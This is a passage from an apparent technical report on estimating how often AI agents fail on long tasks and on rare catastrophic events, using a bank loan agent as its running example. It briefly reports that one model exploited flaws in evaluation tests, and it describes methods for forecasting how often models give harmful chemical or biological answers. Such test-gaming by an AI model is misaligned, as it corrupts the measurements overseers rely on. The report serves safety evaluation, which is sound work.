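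If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at other success levels. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the data, puts the 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon across models.

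Ord called his evidence "merely suggestive" because he had not formally compared the curves and did not know whether the pattern held for other tasks. He also measured task length in minutes of human work, not in minutes or steps of the agent's run. People did not fail at a constant rate, since they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

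In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. But METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The Weibull's 99% horizon was also only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, so a bank that needs 99% reliability can't get a usable figure from either.

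### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, 23,392 runs in total. With a standard ReAct agent, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (those that would take a person up to five minutes), 59.8% on medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long tasks (30 minutes to two hours) and 52.1% on very long tasks (over two hours).

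Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted that it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. They attribute the gap to errors that lead to more errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it.

The same calculation for other models gives a different picture:

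| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Eight of the ten models did better than a constant rate implies, including all five not in the table. On medium tasks, each counted as two short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted, though two of them by less than two points.

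Even the result for Qwen3 30B depends on treating a long task as four times the length of a short one. Four is close to the ratio of tool calls in Khanal and colleagues' examples, where a short bug fix takes 4 to 6 calls and a long coding task takes 15 to 25. But in human time, a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. Using six lowers the prediction to 19.0%, and the model then does better than predicted.

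Long tasks may also be harder at each step. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. They call this direct evidence of compounding errors, but an agent on its first subtask has had little chance to build on earlier mistakes, so a harder first subtask explains the figure at least as well.

Differences between kinds of task support the same conclusion. From short to very long tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. Llama 3.3 70B completed 37.4% of long tasks but 54.5% of very long ones. Extending a run can't make it less likely to fail, so unless that rise was chance, the two groups of tasks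 must differ in more than length.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the length of one task without changing its difficulty. A bank could test its loan agent on files with 10, 20 and 40 similar payslips and compare the error rate on the tenth payslip with the rate on the fortieth.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Positively correlated errors raise the chance of getting every step right, although Khanal and colleagues also offer a mistaken mathematical argument for the opposite. Correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs, and when a single error is enough to fail a run, further errors in that run make no difference. This is why the ten-stage pipeline succeeded more often when every stage failed on the same files.

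The failure rate can rise during a run if an early error does not end the run but makes a later failure more likely. In the contamination model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, only a contaminated run can fail, so few runs fail early on, when few are contaminated. If contaminated runs never recover, 94.5% of all runs survive ten steps. At a constant failure rate, 57% would survive 100 steps, but in the model only 11% do.

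Recovery removes most of the error from assuming a constant failure rate. With a 0.25 chance of recovery per step, 96.8% of runs survive ten steps. At a constant rate, 72% would survive 100 steps, while the true figure is 64%. The failure rate still rises at first, but it soon levels off at about 0.5% per step, compared with 3% without recovery.

### Losing the weakest runs first

The measured failure rate can fall over time even though no run becomes safer. Suppose half of a bank's files are clear and give the agent a 1% chance of failing each hour, while the other half are poor and give it a 20% chance. In the first hour, 10.5% of runs fail. After ten hours, most runs on poor files have already failed, so nearly 90% of the surviving runs have clear files, and only 3.0% of the survivors fail in the next hour. Extrapolating from the first hour would predict that 33% of runs survive ten hours,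 but 51% do. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

The cause of a falling rate affects whether a bank should split a long job at checkpoints and start a fresh agent after each one. An online forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues against splitting because every fresh agent starts again at the high early failure rate. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour segments, and a job has four of them:

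| Shape of the failure rate | One continuous run | Four fresh starts |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.6 | 78.5% | 65.6% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Rising, k = 1.5 | 43.0% | 65.6% |

The first row supports the post's argument only if the failure rate falls because the agent gets better at the job during the run. If it falls because runs on poor files fail early, a restart does no harm, because a file whose run has lasted this long is probably clear.

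Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into shorter segments, but have not tested this. They estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. If a task had four segments and all had to succeed, the chance of completing it would be 0.929⁴, or 74.5%, which is lower than without splitting. The benefit therefore has to come from checking each segment and repeating the failed ones. If the check caught every failure and each failed segment got one independent second attempt, the chance of completing the task would rise to 98%.

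### Comparing two runs of the same task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the time-horizon curve alone can't show whether the failure rate in METR's data falls within each task or only appears to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. A curve with a falling rate could come from tasks that each have a constant rate, or even a rising one. The tasks do differ in difficulty. METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

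Zhao solves this by looking at pairs of runs on the same task. If each task has a constant rate, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the rate rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao compares the chance that both runs succeed with the chance that one run succeeds on a longer task, and estimates k from the difference in length.

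None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In its newer data, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten models, but there was no such result for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Interpreting k as a change in the failure rate during a run also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, k would exceed 1 even if nothing changed during a run. The same alternative explanation applies to Qwen3 30B, and Zhao agrees that only testing one task at several lengths can rule it out.

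### How far METR's measurements reach

Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that estimates for the strongest models are so noisy because METR has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

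Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgement. Longer tasks should help with the problem above 16 hours, but if they are also different kinds of task, the curve will still combine the effects of length and difficulty.

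OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a similarly slow decline inside the company. In October, agents had an estimated success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%. But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of coding, so a different mix of work at each length could explain why the rate fell only to 35%.

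### From a one-hour test to a 24-hour run

Suppose the bank's agent succeeds in 190 of 200 one-hour tests, or 95%, and the bank wants to let it work for 24 hours on a single large application. The table extrapolates with a k of 0.6, which is Ord's figure, and 1.5, which is close to the middle of Zhao's estimates for METR's newer data:

| Length of run | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | Constant rate | Rising rate, k = 1.5 |
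|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 89% | 81% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 66% | 31% |
| 24 hours | 71% | 29% | 0.2% |

All three columns fit the one-hour test perfectly. If the failure rate is constant, the test's sampling error gives the 24-hour figure a 95% interval of about 10% to 56%, but the uncertainty about how the rate changes over time matters more.

The outer columns come from the same data and need not contradict each other. Ord's k describes an average over many different tasks, from which the hard ones drop out early, while Zhao's describes one task attempted repeatedly. If the 200 tests covered a wide variety of applications, a falling failure rate is the more natural guess. If they were 200 attempts at much the same application, there would be no early loss of hard tasks, and a rising rate becomes a serious possibility.

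METR would count a day spent on 24 separate one-hour applications as a one-hour task done 24 times, not as a 24-hour task. If the agent starts each application with an empty context and the failures are independent, the chance of getting all 24 right is 29% for any value of k.

For the single large application, the bank should test longer runs and record when each one fails. The failure rate for each hour is the number of failures in that hour divided by the number of runs still going when it began. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach over 20 steps to measure when agents end an episode. With 200 four-hour runs, the standard error would be about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish 81% from 66% and usually from 89%. A four-hour test would miss a failure rate that starts to rise later, for instance when the agent's context window fills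 up in the tenth hour.

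## How can very rare failures be estimated?

A few hundred test runs can measure a failure rate of several percent, but a bank may also care about much rarer failures. If it handles 100,000 loan applications a year, one wrongful approval per 10,000 runs means ten a year.

### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 5,000 independent runs contain no failures is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the estimate is then zero. Exactly one run fails 30% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1 in 5,000, twice the true value. More failures give even higher estimates, so no result gives the right answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) adds that a sample this small can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

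A test without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs exclude only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 5,000 clean runs, the limit is 6 in 10,000. To exclude rates above 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean runs. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail at least once in that many runs about a quarter of the time.

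Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than setting an upper limit on it. For a rare failure with true probability p, the relative error after n runs (the standard error divided by p) is roughly 1/√(np). If p is 1 in 10,000, the relative error is 158% with 4,000 runs and 10% with a million.

### Making faults more common

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Suppose incomes are misread in one file in 1,000 and a tenth of those misreadings lead to a wrongful approval, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester injects a misreading into half of the runs. Misreadings are now 500 times as common as in normal use, so each failure that follows one counts as 1/500 of a failure. In 5,000 runs, about 250 fail. Together they count as half a failure, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

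The general estimator is:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ wᵢFᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run in normal use, p(xᵢ), divided by its probability in the test, q(xᵢ). In the example, the relative error is about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.6 million runs to achieve the same relative error.

The 6% leaves out any uncertainty about how often incomes are misread in normal use, on which the weights depend.

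The tester should also leave the fault out of some runs. If every run had the fault, the test would still measure the risk from misreadings, but it could never produce a failure that happens without a misreading.

### How a poor choice ruins the estimate

Now suppose misread incomes cause only half of the wrongful approvals, and an outdated copy of the lending policy causes the rest. Each fault affects one run in 1,000, the two never occur together, and 5% of affected runs fail. The tester knows only about misreadings and again injects them into half of the runs. The test system loads the outdated policy in only one run in 100,000.

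In 99.75% of such tests, none of the 5,000 runs fails because of the outdated policy. The estimate is then about half the true rate, but it looks precise because it rests on about 125 failures. In the other 0.25% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all possible tests equals the true rate, but almost any test the bank runs will give about half that rate.

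Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their formula for the variance separates it from the ordinary shortage of failures:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term shrinks as r, the share of test runs that fail, increases. D measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the natural mix. D is zero if misreadings are the only cause of failure. Adding the neglected policy fault raises D to about 12,500 and the relative error to about 1,000%, compared with 141% for 5,000 ordinary runs. A large D can easily go unnoticed because the failures that would reveal it almost never occur in the test.

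Changing a language model's behaviour makes the weights harder to control, because the weight of a text is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, and small differences compound. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000.

### Restarting from near failures

Multilevel splitting leaves the faults at their natural rates. It saves runs that come closer to failure and restarts from them. Suppose a wrongful payment from a different pipeline requires four events in order, each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened:

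1. A wrong income enters the record.
2. The policy check accepts it.
3. The approving agent orders the payment.
4. The payment leaves before a reviewer stops it.

The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the 100 or so in which a wrong income enters the record. From those saved points, the tester starts 1,000 new runs, saves the ones that pass the policy check, and repeats the process for the last two events. The estimate is the product of the four observed fractions.

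If all the runs at each level are independent, the squared relative errors add up:

(relative error)² ≈ 4 × (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.036

The relative error is therefore about 19% with 4,000 runs, some of which start partway through. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 full runs to reach the same relative error.

Real restarts are less independent. Suppose ten of the 100 saved records come from illegible scans that always pass the policy check, and the other 90 never pass. If ten runs start from each record, all ten give the same result. Even if the last two levels are ideal, the relative error rises to about 34%.

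Subset simulation multiplies the same kind of conditional probabilities but doesn't need to restart a run in the middle. It makes small random changes to the inputs that came closest to failure, runs the system again, and keeps only changes that stay beyond the current threshold. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, note that engineers have used it on structures for over two decades, usually with a probability of 0.1 per level. They estimate that it needs about 100,000 samples for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling at 10% relative error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method, adaptive multilevel splitting, which also sets each threshold from the scores observed so far.

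### What an agent pipeline needs

Splitting is easy in a Markov model because a saved run consists of only a state and a clock time. Splitting runs of a live pipeline requires an environment that a program can copy and restore. If the tester continues a loan application ten times from the same point, each run needs its own copy of the database, files and pending tool calls as they stood at that point. The tools have to be simulated, because the tester can't undo real actions such as sending an email.

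The tester must also restore the model's context, including earlier messages, tool replies and any stored memory. Each copy must then continue with its own random sampling, because at a temperature of zero the ten copies would mostly repeat each other.

The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of how close a run is to failure. A pipeline with several checks provides natural levels, but an agent that deletes a database with one command may give no warning. Yang and colleagues note that it is easy to tell whether an agent deleted important data, but no natural score measures how close it came. Having too few levels also removes most of the benefit. If runs reach the only intermediate level with probability 0.1 and go on from there to failure with probability 0.001, 2,000 runs at each of the two stages give a relative error of 71%.

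In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measure matters. They had a small model write stories from a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. At fixed points, their program sorted the partial stories into groups, copied stories in sparse groups and dropped some from crowded ones. Each story had a weight that kept the estimate unbiased regardless of how the program formed the groups.

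| How the program grouped partial stories | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity | 1.01 to 2.16 |

Random grouping needed more than five times as many samples as ordinary sampling. Toxicity alone was also a poor guide, perhaps because the opening words of a story rarely show how it will end. The best measure in the table only doubled the efficiency, far less than the gain calculated for four levels in the ideal case.

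Wang, Dong and colleagues instead learned a measure of closeness from labelled examples, using the internal activity of a safety classifier. Their estimates for attempts to make a language model break its safety rules differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. The reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be much larger.

### Learning from weaker agents

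Before language-model agents existed, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), using agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training attempts, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. A test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of recording no falls.

There were too few falls to learn what caused them, so the researchers trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more common. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. The researchers then sampled starting conditions with a probability proportional to their natural frequency times the square root of the predicted chance of failure, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Using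 the square root gives the lowest variance if the predictions are perfect.

| Median runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every important way of failing. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 runs with the predictor instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, that is a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 3,000-fold for finding a failure.

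The method assumes that the weaker agents' failures are related to the final agent's. A bank could train a similar predictor on logs from older versions of its loan agent, but the predictor might miss a failure that only the new version produces. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary tests and using the result of those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

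### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Even a model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may comply if people ask in enough different ways. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to forecast the risk from a large number of them. For each sampled query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to make the forecast.

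The line relates the logarithm of the number of queries to −log(−log p), where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among that many queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts the same proportional fall with each further tenfold increase in queries. That gives probabilities of about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

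To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made each forecast from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared it with the highest probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, underestimated it in 72%.

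They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They reused queries to build sets of more than 100,000, which slightly understates the true risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because a single pass through the model can compute it. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Another test covered power-seeking and self-preservation, but it used multiple-choice questions, which may not show what an agent would do with real tools.

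The small and large sets always came from the same source, so the tests don't show what happens when attackers adapt. The tests also didn't check forecasts for the millions or billions of queries a widely used model receives.

### Sampling from an altered language model

The forecasts need a probability for each query, and estimating it by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model. A tester therefore needs access to the model's internals and token probabilities, which a bank that rents a model may not have.

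Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss most failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for probabilities around 10⁻⁴, which it estimated from 500 samples. But agreement at 10⁻⁴ is weak evidence of accuracy, because the 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a reference would contain only one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time.

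Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate separately, such as whether a particular token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For 60 events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value, with 128 samples per estimate. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples.

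That extra computation is worthwhile only for rare events. When three words had a 0.0026 probability of appearing in a given order, ordinary sampling needed about one-sixtieth as much computation as the altered model. For another three words, with a probability of about one in 800,000, the altered model needed 35 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

The training score doesn't have to define the failure exactly. If an agent has to gain permission and then issue a delete command, the tester can train the altered copy to issue delete commands more often and count only the runs that delete data. In the loan example, the tester could train the copy to call the payment tool more often. Some of those calls would be harmless and waste samples, but a training signal that misses one route to a wrongful payment could leave that route out of the estimate almost entirely.

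## How can a failure estimate be checked?

A bank that estimates a 2% failure rate for its loan pipeline has three things to check: whether the analyst did the calculation correctly, whether the injected faults tested what the experimenters wanted to test, and whether the predicted failures match the ones that later occur. An estimate can pass one of these checks and fail the other two.

### Repeating the calculation

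The calculation is the easiest part to check because an analyst can usually do it in more than one way. For the loan model with fast containment, the formula and the matrix exponential both give a failure probability of 0.196 within four hours, and a simulation with 5,000 trajectories should come within about 0.011 of that. A simulated result of 0.23 would be six standard errors away, most likely because of a programming mistake. The analyst can also test extreme cases, where the model should give 0.551 with no containment and zero with a horizon of zero.

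These checks cannot detect a wrong input, so the uncalibrated scores for the warehouse robot and the banking agent could pass all of them.

### Injected faults that disappear

*From Logs to Faults* measured how often its document-search pipelines absorbed an injection, so that no fault appeared. Language-model judges, who did not know where or whether the researchers had injected anything, examined 634 injected runs and confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in 345 of them (54%). The researchers then chose 480 of these runs as a test set and favoured confirmed faults, which raised the confirmed share to 67%:

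| Stage | Injected runs | Fault confirmed | Wrong answers among confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | 60 | 60 (100%) | 17 (28%) |
| Encoding it for the search | 150 | 150 (100%) | 19 (13%) |
| Retrieving passages | 60 | 50 (83%) | 49 (98%) |
| Ranking the passages | 60 | 29 (48%) | 26 (90%) |
| Writing the answer | 150 | 33 (22%) | 17 (52%) |
| All | 480 | 322 (67%) | 128 (40%) |

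In the last stage, the injector buried the evidence among passages about similar subjects, and the model usually found it anyway.

Only five of the 158 absorbed injections ended in a wrong answer, so discarding the absorbed runs raises the failure rate from 28% of all injected runs to 40% of confirmed ones. For the answer-writing stage, it rises from at most 15% to 52%.

A failure rate can be calculated per injected fault or per resulting error, but it must be multiplied by the frequency of the same event. Suppose a bank smudges 100 payslips, the extraction agent misreads 40 of them, and 30 of those misreadings lead to a wrongful approval. The failure rate is 30% per smudged payslip and 75% per misread income. If 2% of real payslips are smudged, the pipeline wrongly approves 0.6% of applications for this reason (2% × 30%). Multiplying the 2% by 75% would give 1.5%, which is 2.5 times the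 correct figure.

Zhou and colleagues left out runs in which the injection never reached its target, and an analyst should do the same, because those runs don't show how the agents respond. Runs in which the pipeline absorbed the injection should still be counted, since the injection did reach the pipeline and the pipeline coped with it.

### The same fault and outcome with different evidence

Even a fault that takes full effect may not test what the experimenter intended. Suppose a tool reports that it has corrected a customer's income when it has changed nothing, and the loan agent relies on the report. The agent may have seen the old figure still in the record and ignored it, or it may have trusted the tool without checking the record. The bank would need a different fix in each case.

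He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separated these cases using 120 customer-service tasks from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. They injected one of four faults into each task: an earlier return date, the wrong payment type, the wrong option for an ordered item, or a tool that reports success without changing the reservation. They accepted a task only if an agent could find contradicting evidence with its ordinary tools before it first used the false information. Five models attempted the tasks they had already solved without a fault, for 1,191 runs in total.

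For each run, the researchers recorded whether the agent treated the false information as true, which they call adoption. They also recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared. These are the results for the false report of success, using one run per model and task. The number of runs in each row is worked out from the published percentages:

| When the evidence appeared | Runs | Adopted the fault |
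|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% measures how often the fault spread. Citing it as the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence would overstate that rate by more than a factor of two, because 84 of the 101 agents that adopted the fault had not yet seen any contrary evidence.

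Seeing contradictory evidence did not always prevent a run from adopting a fault. All 149 runs given the false return date adopted it, even though the same message included the outbound flight that contradicted it.

Small details of the test can also change the result. In 115 matched pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation after an update. Adoption rose from 66% to 100%, and the number of runs where the evidence appeared in time fell from 54 to zero. A bank whose tools lack such a cue shouldn't rely on a rate from a test that had one.

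Of the 27 agents that received the evidence too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false report by the end of the run. But if an agent has already released a loan, withdrawing its endorsement does not recover the money, so the bank also has to check its accounts.

### How the fault mix can reverse a ranking

A pipeline's risk in use also depends on how often each fault occurs. Benchmark designers usually choose the mix of faults, so the overall scores can rank two pipelines in the wrong order for a bank that sees a different mix.

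*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with five kinds of tool fault. The researchers automatically ran a recovery route for every task to check that the correct answer was still reachable, since an impossible task can't measure an agent's ability to recover. Model rankings were fairly stable across types of task but changed markedly across types of fault.

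Two of their models make a useful example. GPT-5.4 failed 64.2% of tasks when a tool timed out or crashed, and GLM-5.1 failed 58.9%. When a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format, GPT-5.4 failed only 27.3% and GLM-5.1 failed 44.3%. Suppose two banks each see 50 tool faults per 1,000 tasks, and these failure rates apply to their pipelines:

| | Failures per 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.4 | Failures per 1,000 tasks, GLM-5.1 |
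|---|---|---|
| First bank: 45 crashes, 5 format changes | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| Second bank: 10 crashes, 40 format changes | 17.3 | 23.6 |

The first bank should prefer GLM-5.1 and the second GPT-5.4. The ranking reverses when format changes make up about 24% of the faults. GPT-5.4 has the higher overall benchmark score, 45.3% to 42.0%, but that score depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers built.

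The first bank's choice is less certain than it looks in the table. With an average of about 220 tasks per fault type, chance could explain the five-point gap on crashes. The figures also include tasks that the models would have failed even without a fault.

### Comparing predictions with later failures

A back-test compares a prediction with failures that the analyst did not use to make it. If the bank predicts a 2% failure rate and then records 200 runs, it should expect about four failures. If the prediction is right and the runs are independent, the chance of nine or more failures is only about 2%, so nine would be a good reason to doubt the model.

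Fewer than nine failures in 200 runs is weak evidence that the model is right. If the true rate were 4%, twice the prediction, this result would still occur 59% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the equivalent threshold is 30 failures, and a true rate of 4% would produce at least that many about 95% of the time.

The bank should also allow for uncertainty in the prediction. Suppose the 2% is an average, because the analyst thought rates of 1% and 3% were equally likely. The chance of nine or more failures is then about 7.5%, so nine failures would be a stronger sign that the true rate is 3% than that the whole model is wrong. A bank that ran the 200-run test every month would also have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even with a perfect model.

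A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. Say the model predicts a 1% failure rate for 500 clear scans and 10% for 100 poor ones, or 15 failures in all. If the bank sees 14 failures, 13 of them on clear scans, the total is close to the prediction but both rates are far off. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% chance of failure do fail, and likewise at other levels. Checking this requires enough runs at each level.

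### Past incidents as the answer key

Many organisations already have records of past failures and might prefer to test a model on those. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, did this for computers that train AI models. They studied the hardware and its repair software, not language-model agents, but testing against old records poses the same problem in both cases.

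Researchers used 72,550 repair tickets from four years of operation to graph how faults spread between hardware, firmware, management software and the system that schedules repairs. The existing tests covered seven of the graph's 34 links. In a simulation, the researchers' method for choosing tests covered all 34 with ten scenarios.

The researchers acknowledge that using past incidents as ground truth introduces hindsight. The tickets determined which links were in the graph, and the simulation counted a link as tested if the tickets contained evidence of a fault spreading along it, so full coverage was close to guaranteed. A failure that had never happened could not appear in the graph, so the evaluation could not penalize the method for missing it. The links also came from problems that appeared on the same ticket, which may or may not have had a common cause.

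A fairer back-test would build the graph from the first three years and compare it with the fourth. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a related check by dividing the tickets into four periods. The same 34 links appeared in each, and the probabilities changed by at most 0.06. This is evidence that the graph is stable, but not that it is complete. They recommend rebuilding it regularly from the latest 12 months of tickets, because firmware updates and ageing hardware change the probabilities.

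Their strongest evidence comes from four faults they injected into real hardware of a newer design. All four spread as the graph predicted. If only 47% of the graph's predictions were right, four out of four would still be correct 5% of the time. The tests also revealed behaviour that the graph did not include. One fault made sensors disappear instead of giving bad readings, and the health checker ignored missing sensors.

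### When the judge makes mistakes

A back-test needs a correct count of failures. If a language model does the counting, its errors can be larger than the rate the bank wants to measure. Suppose a judge catches 83% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs. With a true failure rate of 2%, it will flag:

0.83 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.066

The bank would see a failure rate of 6.6%, more than three times the true one, mostly from false alarms. If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure:

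true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate)

When failures are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. The bank would estimate a failure rate of 3.2% if it assumed 4% false alarms, but 0.7% if it assumed 6%. In a 200-run back-test, having people read the 13 or so flagged runs and a random sample of the others would be safer.

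The 83% comes from He and colleagues, who compared automatic judges with human reviewers on 120 faulty runs and 40 clean ones. The judge with that score was given a description of each fault and the evidence against it. Its main weakness was on runs where the agent had resisted the fault. It gave a verdict on 20 of these and wrongly reported in 16 that the agent had adopted the fault. It apparently often detected a fault and inferred from its presence that the agent had relied on it.

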